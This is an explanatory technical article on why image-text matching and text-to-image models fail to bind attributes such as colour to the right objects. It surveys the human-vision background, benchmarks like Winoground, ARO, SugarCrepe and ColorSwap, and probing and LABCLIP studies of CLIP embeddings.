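# Attribute Binding Failures in Vision-Language and Text-to-Image Models

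## What does it mean for an image model to bind an attribute to an object?

An image model binds an attribute to an object when it records or depicts which object the attribute belongs to. This differs from recognising the attributes and objects themselves. Suppose a picture shows a red cube next to a blue sphere, and a model must choose between the captions "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere". Both captions mention the same colours and shapes, and all of them appear in the picture, but only the first caption pairs them correctly. A model that detects red, blue, cube and sphere, but not which colour goes with which shape, has no basis for choosing.

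Models that match pictures with text, models that answer questions about pictures and models that generate pictures from text have all made this mistake, sometimes in scenes barely more complicated than the cube and the sphere.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the distinction exactly. Its "feature code" is a list with one entry per feature, which is 1 if the scene contains that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Its "object code" does the same for every possible object, where an object is a particular combination of features. For the features red, blue, cube and sphere, our picture and its twin with the colours exchanged both have the feature code (1, 1, 1, 1). For the objects red cube, blue sphere, blue cube and red sphere, the picture has the object code (1, 1, 0, 0) and the twin has (0, 0, 1, 1). The object code always determines the feature code, but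 the feature code may not determine the object code when a scene has two or more objects.

Binding information is then the mutual information $I(O;Z)$ between the object code $O$ and a model's internal representation $Z$, or the number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about which objects are present. Some of that reduction may come from the features alone, so Huang and colleagues also define a stricter measure that conditions on the feature code $F$, and prove that $I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$. If a scene is equally likely to be our picture or its twin, exactly one bit of uncertainty remains once $F$ is known, and the stricter measure is how much of that uncertainty $Z$ removes.

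### The binding problem in human vision

Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier. Anne Treisman illustrated it with two coloured letters. If the brain registers the colours red and green separately from the shapes X and O, how does it determine that the X is red? *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that vision registers simple features early and in parallel across the whole scene, but joins them into objects only where attention is focused, one location at a time. The evidence came from search times. Six subjects looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, so they needed both colour and shape to identify the target. Their search times increased linearly with the number of items, consistent with checking items one by one at about 60 milliseconds each. When the same subjects looked for any blue letter or any S among the same distractors,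 each extra item added only about 3 milliseconds on displays that contained a target.

The theory also predicts errors, which Treisman and Gelade call illusory conjunctions, when attention cannot reach every object. *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (Treisman and Hilary Schmidt, 1982, reprinted 2012) gives the example of someone who looks at a red rose, green leaves and a grey vase and sees a green rose and a red vase. Treisman recalls in a later autobiographical essay that when she first tried the displays on herself, she said the experiment was not working because she could see the letters perfectly well, then learned from Schmidt that she had been mixing up their colours. The experiment itself flashed a row of three coloured letters with a black digit at each end. Subjects reported the digits first, which kept them from focusing on any one letter, and then whatever coloured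 letters they could identify. On about a third of trials, they reported a letter from the display in the colour of another letter from the display. This fell to a quarter of trials after Treisman and Schmidt subtracted a baseline for reports of shapes or colours that were not on the card. About half the observers said at some point that they had seen coloured digits, although the experimenters had correctly told them that the digits were always black. *Principles of feature integration in visual perception* (Prinzmetal, 1981) describes another of the 1982 experiments, in which subjects searched for a target such as a red N. They wrongly reported it on 35% of displays that held a green N and a red X, against 22% of displays that held a green N and no red.

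Later work has qualified the theory. Treisman concedes that people can sometimes search for a combination of features in parallel if the features are distinct enough. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, attribute most of the illusory conjunctions in the literature to crowding, the interference between items that stand close together, though not those from the widely spaced displays of 1982. Another paper, *Illusory conjunctions*, points out that the 1982 comparison between loaded and free attention also changed the exposure time and how soon subjects reported what they saw. People do make these errors, but it is less settled how far inattention causes them. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, apply the general idea to image models, proposing that objects interfere with one another when a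 system represents several at once with shared resources, and that human vision avoids this by processing objects one at a time. This remains a hypothesis about the models, since similar errors can have different causes.

### Swap, leakage and omission

Suppose a text-to-image model receives the prompt "a red cube and a blue sphere". If it returns a blue cube and a red sphere, the two objects have exchanged attributes, and the error is a swap. If it returns a red cube and a sphere with red patches, or a red cube on a red floor that wasn't in the prompt, the red has leaked. If it returns only a red cube, the error is an omission.

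Feng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, make the same distinctions under slightly different names. In their standard example of a swap, the generator Stable Diffusion was given the prompt "a brown bench in front of a white building" and drew a white bench and a brown building. They treat all three faults as one research problem, which, as they admit, stretches the definition of attribute binding. If an image has no sphere in it, the blue has nothing to attach to, so the image neither passes nor fails a test of binding. A score that counts only fully correct images therefore mixes missing objects with binding errors. *Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis with Attention Map Control of Diffusion Models* (2023) uses different categories, listing attribute leakage, entity leakage and missing entities, with no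 separate entry for swaps. A figure for "leakage" in one paper may therefore include errors that another paper counts as swaps.

Models that output text or scores can also swap attributes. A chat model does this when it describes our picture as a blue cube and a red sphere. For a matching model, "swap" usually refers to the test item, a caption in which someone has deliberately exchanged the attributes. The model fails if it scores that caption at least as high as the true one.

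### Three kinds of model

**Dual encoders.** The best-known dual encoder is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One network turns the image into a vector $u$, and a second network turns the caption into a vector $v$ of the same length. (Researchers call such vectors embeddings.) The match score is the cosine of the angle between them:

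$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The two networks exchange no information before this step, so the score can depend on the picture only through $u$ and on the caption only through $v$. The text network is a transformer, which computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). CLIP keeps only the vector for the token that marks the end of the caption and projects it into the space that images and captions share.

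Training works on batches of $N$ matching pairs. CLIP scores every image against every caption, which gives $N \times N$ scores $s_{ij}$ for image $i$ and caption $j$, and minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image out of the $N$ in the batch, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. This training is contrastive because the loss falls when a true pair scores higher relative to the mismatched pairs in its batch. The temperature $\tau$, also learned during training, controls how strongly differences in score affect the loss. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs.

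The binding margin is the model's score for a picture with its true caption minus its score for the same picture with the swapped caption. A positive margin means that the model ranks the two captions correctly.

**Multimodal chat models.** A chat model that accepts pictures is a language model with an image encoder in front of it. In a common design, the encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small patches and outputs a vector for each one. A small network called the projector then converts each patch vector to the length of the language model's word embeddings. The resulting image tokens enter the input sequence alongside the tokens of the user's question, and the language model processes the whole sequence to produce the answer one token at a time. The image encoder is often the image half of a dual encoder, but the chat model receives a vector for each patch, whereas CLIP's score uses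 one vector for the whole picture. A patch from the left of our picture can carry "red" and "cube" together because both are there, much as location joins features in Treisman's theory. The language model still has to pick out the right patches to answer the question.

**Text-to-image models.** Feng and colleagues describe the 2022 version of Stable Diffusion as having a text encoder and a denoiser. The text encoder is CLIP's, with its weights frozen, and it passes the denoiser the whole sequence of token embeddings, one for each token of the prompt. The denoiser starts from a grid of random noise that represents the image in compressed form. At each step it estimates the remaining noise and subtracts that estimate. A decoder then expands the clean grid into a full-size image.

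The prompt enters through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Each position in the grid supplies a query vector, and each prompt token supplies a key vector and a value vector. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ the length of a query, the layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The model compares each position's query with every token's key, divides the results by $\sqrt{d}$ to keep them in a workable range, and applies a softmax to turn each position's results into positive weights that add up to one. These weights are the attention map. Each position then receives the average of the token values under its weights. If a position where the sphere is forming puts weight 0.5 on "sphere" and 0.4 on "blue", it receives mostly the values of those two tokens. If the 0.4 goes to "red" instead,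 the sphere starts to turn red.

A misplaced colour can come from the text embeddings as well as from a wrong attention map. CLIP's text encoder computes each token's embedding from that token and all the tokens before it, so if "red" appears earlier in the prompt, the embedding for "sphere" can contain some information about "red" before the denoiser runs.

### The bag of words

A bag of words is a representation that keeps the set of concepts in a caption or picture and loses how they are paired or ordered. The simplest version gives every concept a fixed vector and adds the vectors up. Write $e_{\text{red}}$ for the vector of "red", and so on (the "a"s and the "and" are the same in both captions and drop out of the comparison). Then

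$$v(\text{red cube, blue sphere}) = e_{\text{red}} + e_{\text{cube}} + e_{\text{blue}} + e_{\text{sphere}}$$

$$v(\text{blue cube, red sphere}) = e_{\text{blue}} + e_{\text{cube}} + e_{\text{red}} + e_{\text{sphere}}$$

Addition ignores order, so these are the same vector. Both captions therefore get the same score against any image, and the binding margin is zero however good the image encoder and concept vectors are. In the terms of Huang and colleagues, such a sum can contain the complete feature code and still provide none of the missing bit.

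Binding can also fail on the image side. Suppose the text encoder gives the two captions different vectors but the image vector is a plain sum. Our picture and the version with the colours swapped then have the same vector, so the model picks the same caption for both pictures and gets at most one right. A generator would have the same problem if its denoiser received only such a sum, because both prompts would give it identical input. A vector need not be a plain sum, though, and codes that add a term for each pairing do separate the two captions.

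A bag of words is enough for many tasks, which helps explain why its failure to record which attribute belongs to which object is easy to overlook. When choosing a training method for CLIP, Radford and colleagues compared a transformer that predicted captions word by word with a much simpler model that predicted only which words a caption contained. The simpler model learned to recognise the categories in ImageNet, a standard photo-classification test, three times as fast. Each ImageNet photo is scored on a single label, so the test doesn't measure whether a model pairs attributes with objects correctly. The finished CLIP's text encoder takes word order into account, so it can give different vectors to two captions that pair the same words differently. How close its embeddings come to a bag of words depends on what it learned in training, and testing this requires captions that differ only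 in the pairing.

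## How well do image-text matching models detect swapped attributes?

CLIP detects swapped attributes only a little better than guessing. Given a picture, its true caption and a swapped one, it scores the true caption higher about 62 to 64% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and people get nearly all such items right. Later dual encoders do better, by a margin that depends on the scoring rule. Some of the best-known tests also have a flaw that lets a text-only model do well on them.

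### Scoring two pictures and two captions

Much of this work borrows its design from *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022). Four experts put together its 400 items by hand, using stock photographs. Each item has two pictures and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, so that each caption fits one picture better than the other. In one item, the first picture shows some plants surrounding a lightbulb and the second shows a lightbulb surrounding some plants.

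A matching model scores all four combinations of picture and caption. Suppose it returns the following scores (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| | "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1: plants around a bulb | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Picture 2: plants inside a bulb | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The model earns the text score if it ranks the true caption first for both pictures, which it does here by margins of 0.02 and 0.01. It earns the image score if it ranks the right picture first for both captions. It misses that score because the first caption gets 0.33 with the wrong picture and only 0.30 with the right one. The group score requires both, so the model fails the item.

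A model that assigned scores at random would average 25% on the text score and 25% on the image score, because each requires two independent comparisons to be correct. It would average 16.7% on the group score, because the two correct combinations must score highest of the four, which happens one time in six.

Thrush and colleagues measured human performance by showing crowd workers one picture and one caption at a time and asking whether they matched. At least ten workers judged each combination, and its score was the share who said yes. People got 89.5% on text, 88.5% on image and 85.5% on group, while a small version of CLIP got 30.75%, 10.5% and 8%. None of the models tested beat chance on the image or group score, and only one paired the lightbulb item correctly, by a margin of 0.00013.

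A trained model can do worse than random numbers because its scores, unlike random ones, aren't independent of each other. If a model gives the two captions almost the same vector, whichever picture scores higher with one caption will usually score higher with the other, and the model fails the image score. We would therefore expect a group score below chance from a model that treats captions almost as bags of words. Thrush and colleagues found the clearest cases among items whose two pictures came from the same photo series, where most models had a group score of zero.

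### Why Winoground is a poor test of attributes

Only some of Winoground's word-order changes are attribute swaps. Thrush and colleagues count 141 items that swap objects, 233 that swap "relations" and 26 that do both. Their relations category includes adjectives, verbs, prepositions and adverbs, so CLIP's group score of 5.6% on the relation items isn't a measure of attribute binding. The lightbulb item has no attribute to bind, and a model could recognise both objects but still misinterpret "surrounding".

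Many Winoground items also require skills that have little to do with combining words. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 400 items in *Why is Winoground Hard?* and tagged those with additional difficulties. In 38 items, something essential is tiny, blurred or hidden in the background, and CLIP's group score on these was zero. Another 56 have an unusual picture, and 50 have an awkward or hard-to-parse caption. By their count, as reported in *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), 19.5% of items need complex reasoning. One of these requires reading the French words for hot and cold, and another requires knowing that a lizard is cold-blooded and a polar bear isn't.

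Some items are ambiguous unless both pictures and both captions are shown together. All ten crowd workers accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both of its pictures, so the human score is probably too low. Other items are in a sense too easy, because the swap changes the meaning of a word and leaves no separate word meanings to combine, as with "banana split".

Diwan and colleagues had CLIP rank all 800 captions for each picture. The right caption was among the top two only 47.9% of the time. A model that couldn't tell an item's two captions apart could still score 100% by ranking both at the top. So for about half the pictures, CLIP had trouble with something other than word order.

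The models still did badly on the 171 items that remained after Diwan and colleagues removed every tagged item. These items test composition directly. CLIP beat chance on all three scores for only one tag, which covers items like "banana split". Winoground is good evidence that these models have trouble with composition in general, but its overall score is a poor measure of how well they handle attributes, and it has too few attribute items for precise estimates.

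### Attribute swaps compared with other altered captions

Larger tests use one picture with a true caption and one or more altered captions. Four kinds of alteration are common, and they test different things:

- An attribute swap turns "a girl in a pink shirt holding a blue umbrella" into "a girl in a blue shirt holding a pink umbrella".
- A relation swap turns "the horse is eating the grass" into "the grass is eating the horse". This tests whether a model tracks who does what to whom, and there may be no attribute involved.
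- A shuffle scrambles the words, often into nonsense. A model can reject the result because it's bad English.
- A replacement turns "a blue bike" into "a red bike". If nothing in the picture is red, a bag of words is enough to reject it.

Only attribute-swap tests measure binding directly. Papers often average scores from these and other tests under the name "compositionality", and the average can rise without any improvement in binding.

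Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) introduced the first large set of attribute swaps in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, as part of ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases. They took photographs that already had human labels for objects and attributes, cropped each one to the smallest box containing two labelled objects, and used a template to write a true and a swapped caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". The attribute part has 28,748 cases and 117 pairs of attributes. CLIP scored 62%, where chance is 50%. Three other matching models scored higher, with FLAVA at 73%, X-VLM at 87% and BLIP at 88%.

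Results on the other parts of ARO were quite different. On 23,937 relation swaps, most models scored near or below 50%, and FLAVA scored 25%. In the word-order part, models had to pick the true caption over four scrambled versions. FLAVA, which had done reasonably well on attributes, scored below the 20% chance level. Someone who saw only the relation or word-order results would underestimate how well FLAVA and BLIP handle attributes.

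*SugarCrepe*, a later benchmark from Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), allows a cleaner comparison because it contains several kinds of alteration made in a similar way. It has 7,512 items, of which 666 are attribute swaps, and each item pairs one picture with one true and one false caption. Hsieh and colleagues ran 17 CLIP-style models on it. Here are the results for OpenAI's small CLIP and for the model that did best on attribute swaps, a much larger one trained on two billion image-text pairs by the open-source group LAION:

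| Altered caption | Chance | People | Small CLIP | Large LAION model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced object | 50% | 100% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| Replaced attribute | 50% | 99% | 80.1% | 88.1% |
| Swapped attribute | 50% | 100% | 64.0% | 74.9% |

Both models usually detect when a caption names an attribute that isn't in the scene. Their accuracy is 13 to 16 points lower when the attributes are all present but paired with the wrong objects. Difficulty recognising attributes can't explain all of that drop, although the comparison isn't exact because the two sets of items use different captions.

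Larger models were not consistently better at detecting swapped attributes. Among OpenAI's seven CLIP models, attribute-swap accuracy ranged from 62.3% to 68.5%, and the smallest model scored highest. LAION's models were generally better, at 67.6% to 74.9%, but were at least 25 percentage points below people.

### Choosing the true caption without the picture

A person or a language model could guess the true caption in that ARO item without seeing the photograph, because crouched cats and open doors are more common than open cats and crouched doors.

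Hsieh and colleagues used Vera, a text-only model that rates how plausible a statement is, to choose the more plausible caption in each ARO attribute item. Vera was right 82.6% of the time, while none of the 17 CLIP-style models scored above 63.4% on the same items. On one of the word-order sets, a grammar checker scored 74.3%, compared with 44.9% for the best CLIP model.

This flaw casts doubt on high scores and on methods that appear to raise them, but it doesn't explain low scores. BLIP's 88% on ARO could come from binding, a preference for plausible captions, or both, and the test can't distinguish between them. CLIP's 62% is harder to explain away, because an available shortcut would have given it more than 80%.

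Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove the shortcut. They told ChatGPT to write fluent, sensible false captions, then removed by hand any that still described the picture correctly. Finally, they measured two gaps for each item: how much more plausible Vera rated the true caption than the false one, and how much more grammatical the grammar checker rated it. They placed the items on a 100 by 100 grid according to these gaps and kept the same number in each cell as in the opposite cell, where both gaps have the reverse sign. In the remaining items, the true caption was more plausible about as often as it was less plausible. Vera's accuracy on attribute swaps fell to 49.4% and the grammar checker's to 50%.

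The filter worked against the two models that Hsieh and colleagues used to build it, and much less well against others. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 benchmarks and tried new text-only models on several of them. For SugarCrepe's attribute swaps they reported:

| Model | Receives the picture? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP | Yes | 64.0% |
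| LLaMA2-13B, a language model | No | 71.5% |
| Captioning model with the picture withheld | No | 77.6% |
| Text-only caption model, further trained on COCO captions | No | 78.8% |

All three text-only results are higher than CLIP's, and the last two also beat the 74.9% that Hsieh and colleagues found for the best of their 17 models. Further training on captions from COCO, a photo collection, helped because SugarCrepe's pictures and true captions come from it.

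People wrote SugarCrepe's true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones, so any systematic difference between the two kinds of writing can reveal which caption is true. A filter removes only the clues that its own models can detect. Across SugarCrepe's seven kinds of item, the filter's grammar checker averaged 52.7% accuracy. Two classifiers from the same family, trained for other tasks, averaged 67.8% and 68.5%, and the language model Flan-T5-XL averaged 79.5%. Length is a strong clue in items where ChatGPT added something to the caption, but it matters less for swaps. LLaMA's accuracy on attribute swaps was 69.5% without a correction for length and 71.5% with one.

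Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, using several of each, and scoring groups of pictures and captions together. Winoground uses this kind of group scoring, and each of its captions is true of one picture and false of the other. A text-only model that prefers one caption must prefer it for both pictures, so it gets exactly one right and its text score is zero, however much it knows about the things the captions describe.

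### Colour swaps with two pictures

*ColorSwap* applies that design to attributes alone. Burapacheep, Gaur and colleagues (2024) made 1,000 items, each with two pictures and two captions that differ only in which colour word goes with which object. They kept 300 for testing. The captions came from annotators, templates and language models, and the pictures came from image generators. Because the generators often mixed up the colours, annotators checked the pictures and discarded an item if none of the pictures fitted. There is no published human score, but the items are simple by design.

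The results on the test items were:

| Model | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 35.7% | 14.7% | 11.7% |
| SigLIP | 61.7% | 37.0% | 30.3% |
| BLIP, separate embeddings | 75.7% | 56.0% | 51.0% |
| BLIP, joint processing | 94.7% | 89.0% | 87.3% |

CLIP's text score of 35.7% is consistent with its results on the one-picture tests. If its choices for the two pictures were independent, that score would mean it chose the right caption about 60% of the time for each picture, close to its 62% on ARO and 64% on SugarCrepe. This agreement is reassuring because the three tests use different pictures and captions and have different weaknesses.

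CLIP struggles with the generated images in this dataset only when the two captions name the same objects and colours. When Burapacheep and colleagues replaced the colour-swapped partner in each item with a random picture and caption from the same dataset, CLIP's group score rose from 11.7% to 99.7%. Its low score on the swapped pairs is therefore not explained by a general weakness with generated images, even though it learned mostly from photographs.

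SigLIP, a 2023 dual encoder trained with a different loss, did much better than CLIP but still failed most items. BLIP can match pictures and captions in two ways. It can compare separate embeddings, as CLIP does, or process the picture and caption together before giving a score. On the same items, its group score was 51% with the first method and 87.3% with the second. This suggests that keeping the two inputs separate until the final comparison makes binding harder, but the two methods also use different trained components, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

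Burapacheep and colleagues also trained CLIP further on the 1,400 picture-caption pairs outside the test set, and its group score rose to 63%. Its Winoground score fell from 9% to 6.25%. The training on colours didn't help with Winoground's mixture of other problems, which is another reason to measure attribute swaps separately.

### Does the group score underestimate these models?

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that much of the apparent failure comes from the scoring rule. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of picture $i$ with caption $j$, where $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ are the correct combinations. The group score requires each of these to be higher than both $s_{12}$ and $s_{21}$. Zhu and colleagues propose to compare the two possible ways of pairing everything up, and to count an item as correct if

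$$s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}$$

The invented lightbulb scores pass this test because 0.30 + 0.34 is more than 0.28 + 0.33. The second picture's higher overall scores no longer affect the result.

Rearranging the condition gives $(s_{11} - s_{12}) + (s_{22} - s_{21}) > 0$, so for attribute swaps the two binding margins must have a positive sum. One margin can be negative, so a model could choose the wrong caption for one picture and still pass if it was right about the other by a larger margin.

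The rule assumes that each caption matches exactly one picture, that each picture matches exactly one caption, and that all of them are available during matching. An item's captions and pictures can then be paired in only two ways, so the chance score rises from 16.7% to 50%. Zhu and colleagues point out that training the model on the pairings it chose for the test items, without using the correct answers, can convert a score under their rule into an ordinary group score. They then repeat the process in rounds, training the model first on the pairings with the widest margins and then on less certain ones.

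The results for ColorSwap include the newest dual-encoder scores for attribute swaps covered here. B and L stand for the base and large versions of a model:

| Model | Group score | Matching rule | After training on its own pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | 50.0% | |
| CLIP-B/16 | 12.0% | 77.7% | 85.8% |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 30.3% | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| SigLIP-L/16 | 37.0% | 91.3% | 96.1% |

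Part of the complaint seems right. The group score penalises a model for giving one picture higher scores with every caption, which has nothing to do with binding. The matching results also show that CLIP is not a pure bag of words. A pure bag-of-words model would have margins of exactly zero and never pass, but CLIP-B/16 passes 77.7% of the time. On ColorSwap, SigLIP-B/16 does just as well without information about which two pictures and two captions form an item. When Zhu and colleagues pooled all the test pictures and captions and used the model to find the best one-to-one assignment, it again got 88% right. On Winoground, the same change lowered its score from 67% to 44.4%.

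But the matching rule doesn't show that the models can detect a swap in ordinary use. Someone checking whether a caption fits a photograph usually has no second photograph to compare it with. With only one image, the matching rule reduces to choosing the higher-scoring caption, which is how ARO and SugarCrepe already work. On those benchmarks, which don't use the group score, CLIP got 62% and 64%.

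The comparison with people is also doubtful. Zhu and colleagues report that the chat model GPT-4.1 reaches 91.4% on Winoground under their matching rule, and describe this as the first result above the human score of 85.5%. But the human score is a group score from workers who saw one picture and one caption at a time, and GPT-4.1's own group score was 69.75%. Thrush and colleagues suspected that people would do substantially better if they could see the whole item, which the matching rule lets a model do.

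The dual encoder SigLIP-L/16 fails 63% of colour swaps when every comparison must be correct, but only 8.7% when errors can cancel. Results under the two rules suggest that the pairing of attributes with objects has some effect on the dual encoders' scores, but that other influences often outweigh it.

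## Do CLIP's embeddings record which attribute belongs to which object?

In simple scenes, CLIP's embeddings do record which attribute belongs to which object. When a picture contains two coloured objects, a small classifier can predict from the image embedding which colour belongs to which object, and another can do the same from the caption's embedding. But CLIP's own score, which compares the two embeddings, is close to useless for telling the true caption from one with the colours swapped. So at least part of the failure lies in the comparison. It's harder to say how much, because image embeddings record a smaller share of the pairings in crowded scenes, and a classifier can use information that CLIP's score doesn't.

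If CLIP's embeddings record which attribute belongs to which object, a small change to how image and text embeddings are compared might be enough to fix binding failures. Otherwise, fixing them requires retraining the encoders.

### Reading one object's colour from an embedding

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested the image and text embeddings separately. They generated 5,000 pictures in the style of CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes of simple 3D shapes. Each picture shows two of three shapes (cube, sphere and cylinder), each in one of eight colours, and has a caption such as "red cube and blue sphere".

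They then trained probes, with a separate probe for each shape and each type of embedding. The image probe for cubes works like this:

1. Take every picture that contains a cube and compute its CLIP embedding $u$. CLIP's own weights stay fixed throughout.
2. Give each colour $c$ a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$, and score it as $w_c \cdot u + b_c$. The colour with the highest score is the probe's answer.
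3. Adjust the weights and offsets until the answers match the cubes' true colours in the training pictures.
4. Test the probe on pictures whose combination of two coloured objects did not occur in training.

The probe has to predict the cube's colour, not the sphere's. If $u$ were a bag of words, swapping the two objects' colours would not change the probe's prediction, so the prediction would be wrong for one of the two scenes.

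On the test pictures, the image probes averaged 96% and the text probes 100%. CLIP itself chose the true caption over the swapped one 49% of the time for the training combinations and 58% for the test combinations.

Koishigarina and colleagues compare the probes with random guessing among eight colours, which is right 12% of the time. This baseline is too low, because a perfect bag of words would still show which two colours are in the picture. Guessing between two different colours is right half the time, and in one scene out of eight both objects have the same colour, so no guess is needed. A bag of words could therefore reach $\tfrac{7}{8}\times\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{8}$, or about 56%, and the probes score far above that too.

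A second dataset, PUG:SPARE, avoids the complication because its two objects never share a colour. It has realistic renderings of 12 animals in eight colours. Koishigarina and colleagues made it because an older dataset always put the blue animals on the left and the red ones on the right, so a probe could have predicted an animal's colour from its position. A bag-of-words model can get at most 50% on PUG:SPARE. The image probes got 95% and the text probes 100%, while CLIP's own accuracy was 50%.

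### What a high probe score proves

A probe for binding can succeed on a network that wasn't trained to bind attributes to objects. Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders from random weights to predict which colours a CLEVR scene contained, a task that did not reward linking the colours to objects. Probes on these encoders still reached 66% accuracy on images and 85% on text.

They take this as support for their conclusion, because both figures are well below CLIP's. But both are above the 56% that a true bag of words would allow, so the encoders must have kept some of the pairings. This isn't very surprising for the text encoder, because it receives the words in order and predicting the set of colours doesn't require it to discard that order.

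Untrained networks give a similar result. A follow-up paper, *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026), used a stricter probe that scores every possible coloured object and counts a scene as correct only if all the objects present score higher than the absent ones. The probe was right for 100% of captions and 96% of images with CLIP's embeddings, and for 60% of captions and 71% of images when the same architecture had random weights. A network with random weights scrambles its input but preserves much of the information, which a probe can learn to recover.

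*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews many similar cases from language research and concludes that a probe's accuracy means little without such a baseline. A probe may also memorise its training examples. To check for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising. The paper recommends trusting probes that do well on the real task and badly on the control. By that standard, linear probes like the ones for CLEVR are usually safer than deeper networks. Testing on new combinations of objects also limits how much memorising can help. CLIP's lead over the random network suggests that its training made the pairings easier to decode, but the probe scores don't show that any part of CLIP uses them.

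The perfect text scores also come from an easy test. The probe is given the sentence pattern and the object, and only has to choose among eight colours. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained a language model to reconstruct whole captions from their embeddings. With embeddings from a large CLIP model, it exactly reproduced only 23.6% of captions like "an orange cat and a brown dog". Not all of the failures are binding errors, since it reproduced only 48.4% of captions like "a cat and a dog", which have no attributes to pair. But Kamath and colleagues found that it often attached attributes to the wrong nouns. They also found that being able to recover a property from the text embedding does not guarantee that the vision-language model will match captions to pictures correctly.

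### How two embeddings can record the same pairing and fail to match

Suppose $f$ is a vector for the concepts red, blue, cube and sphere, and each encoder adds something to it for the pairing. The image encoder adds $p$ when the cube is red and subtracts $p$ when the cube is blue. The text encoder does the same with a different vector, $q$. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere then has the embedding $f+p$, its true caption has $f+q$ and the swapped caption has $f-q$. If $f$, $p$ and $q$ are all at right angles to one another,

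$$(f+p)\cdot(f+q) = f\cdot f = (f+p)\cdot(f-q)$$

The two captions get the same score, so the binding margin is zero. A probe could recover which attribute belongs to which object perfectly from either embedding, but comparing the embeddings doesn't detect this information because the image and text encoders store it in different directions.

CLIP's image and text encoders seem to store attribute-object pairings in different directions, rather than losing them as a plain bag of words would. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights of their image probes with those of their text probes. The weights should be similar if both encoders stored the pairings in the same directions, but their cosine similarity was only 0.20 on CLEVR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE.

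If that is the problem, rotating or stretching one set of embeddings should help. Koishigarina and colleagues tried this with a method they call LABCLIP, which multiplies the caption's embedding by a matrix $A$ before the comparison:

$$s_A(u,v) = u \cdot (Av)$$

In the example above, a matrix that leaves $f$ unchanged and turns $q$ into $p$ would raise the binding margin from zero to $2\,p\cdot p$. LABCLIP starts with $A$ as the identity matrix and trains it contrastively on batches that contain each picture's true caption and a swapped one. The encoders stay frozen. For the large CLIP model, $A$ has about 590,000 entries, compared with 428 million weights in CLIP.

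Accuracy at choosing the true caption rose from 58% to 95% on the CLEVR test combinations and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. This is better evidence than the probe scores, because the matrix has to align the two embeddings with each other and can't fit a separate answer for each object. A text-only shortcut is also unlikely, since the swapped captions are as natural as the true ones and describe other possible scenes. After training, the similarity between the image and text probes' weights rose to 0.75 on CLEVR and 0.65 on PUG:SPARE.

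The results on photographs are harder to interpret. Koishigarina and colleagues trained LABCLIP for a smaller CLIP model on captions from COCO and, separately, from CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web. They shuffled the nouns and adjectives to make false captions. They compared it with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had retrained on captions altered in the same way:

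| Model | ARO attribute swaps | SugarCrepe swaps | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| NegCLIP | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| LABCLIP, trained on COCO | 69% | 74% | 46% |
| LABCLIP, trained on CC3M | 68% | 68% | 51% |

(The SugarCrepe column combines attribute swaps with object swaps.) LABCLIP nearly matches NegCLIP on the swaps when both are trained on COCO, although it trains about 262,000 parameters and NegCLIP retrains all 151 million. But some of LABCLIP's gain may have nothing to do with binding. If $m$ is the average of all image embeddings, the score $u\cdot(Av)$ includes the term $m\cdot(Av)$, which is the same for every picture and depends only on the caption. By adjusting that term, LABCLIP can learn to reject captions that sound wrong, such as a shuffled training caption that describes "a red moped on a helmet man". A preference for plausible captions is enough to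 do well on ARO's attribute swaps.

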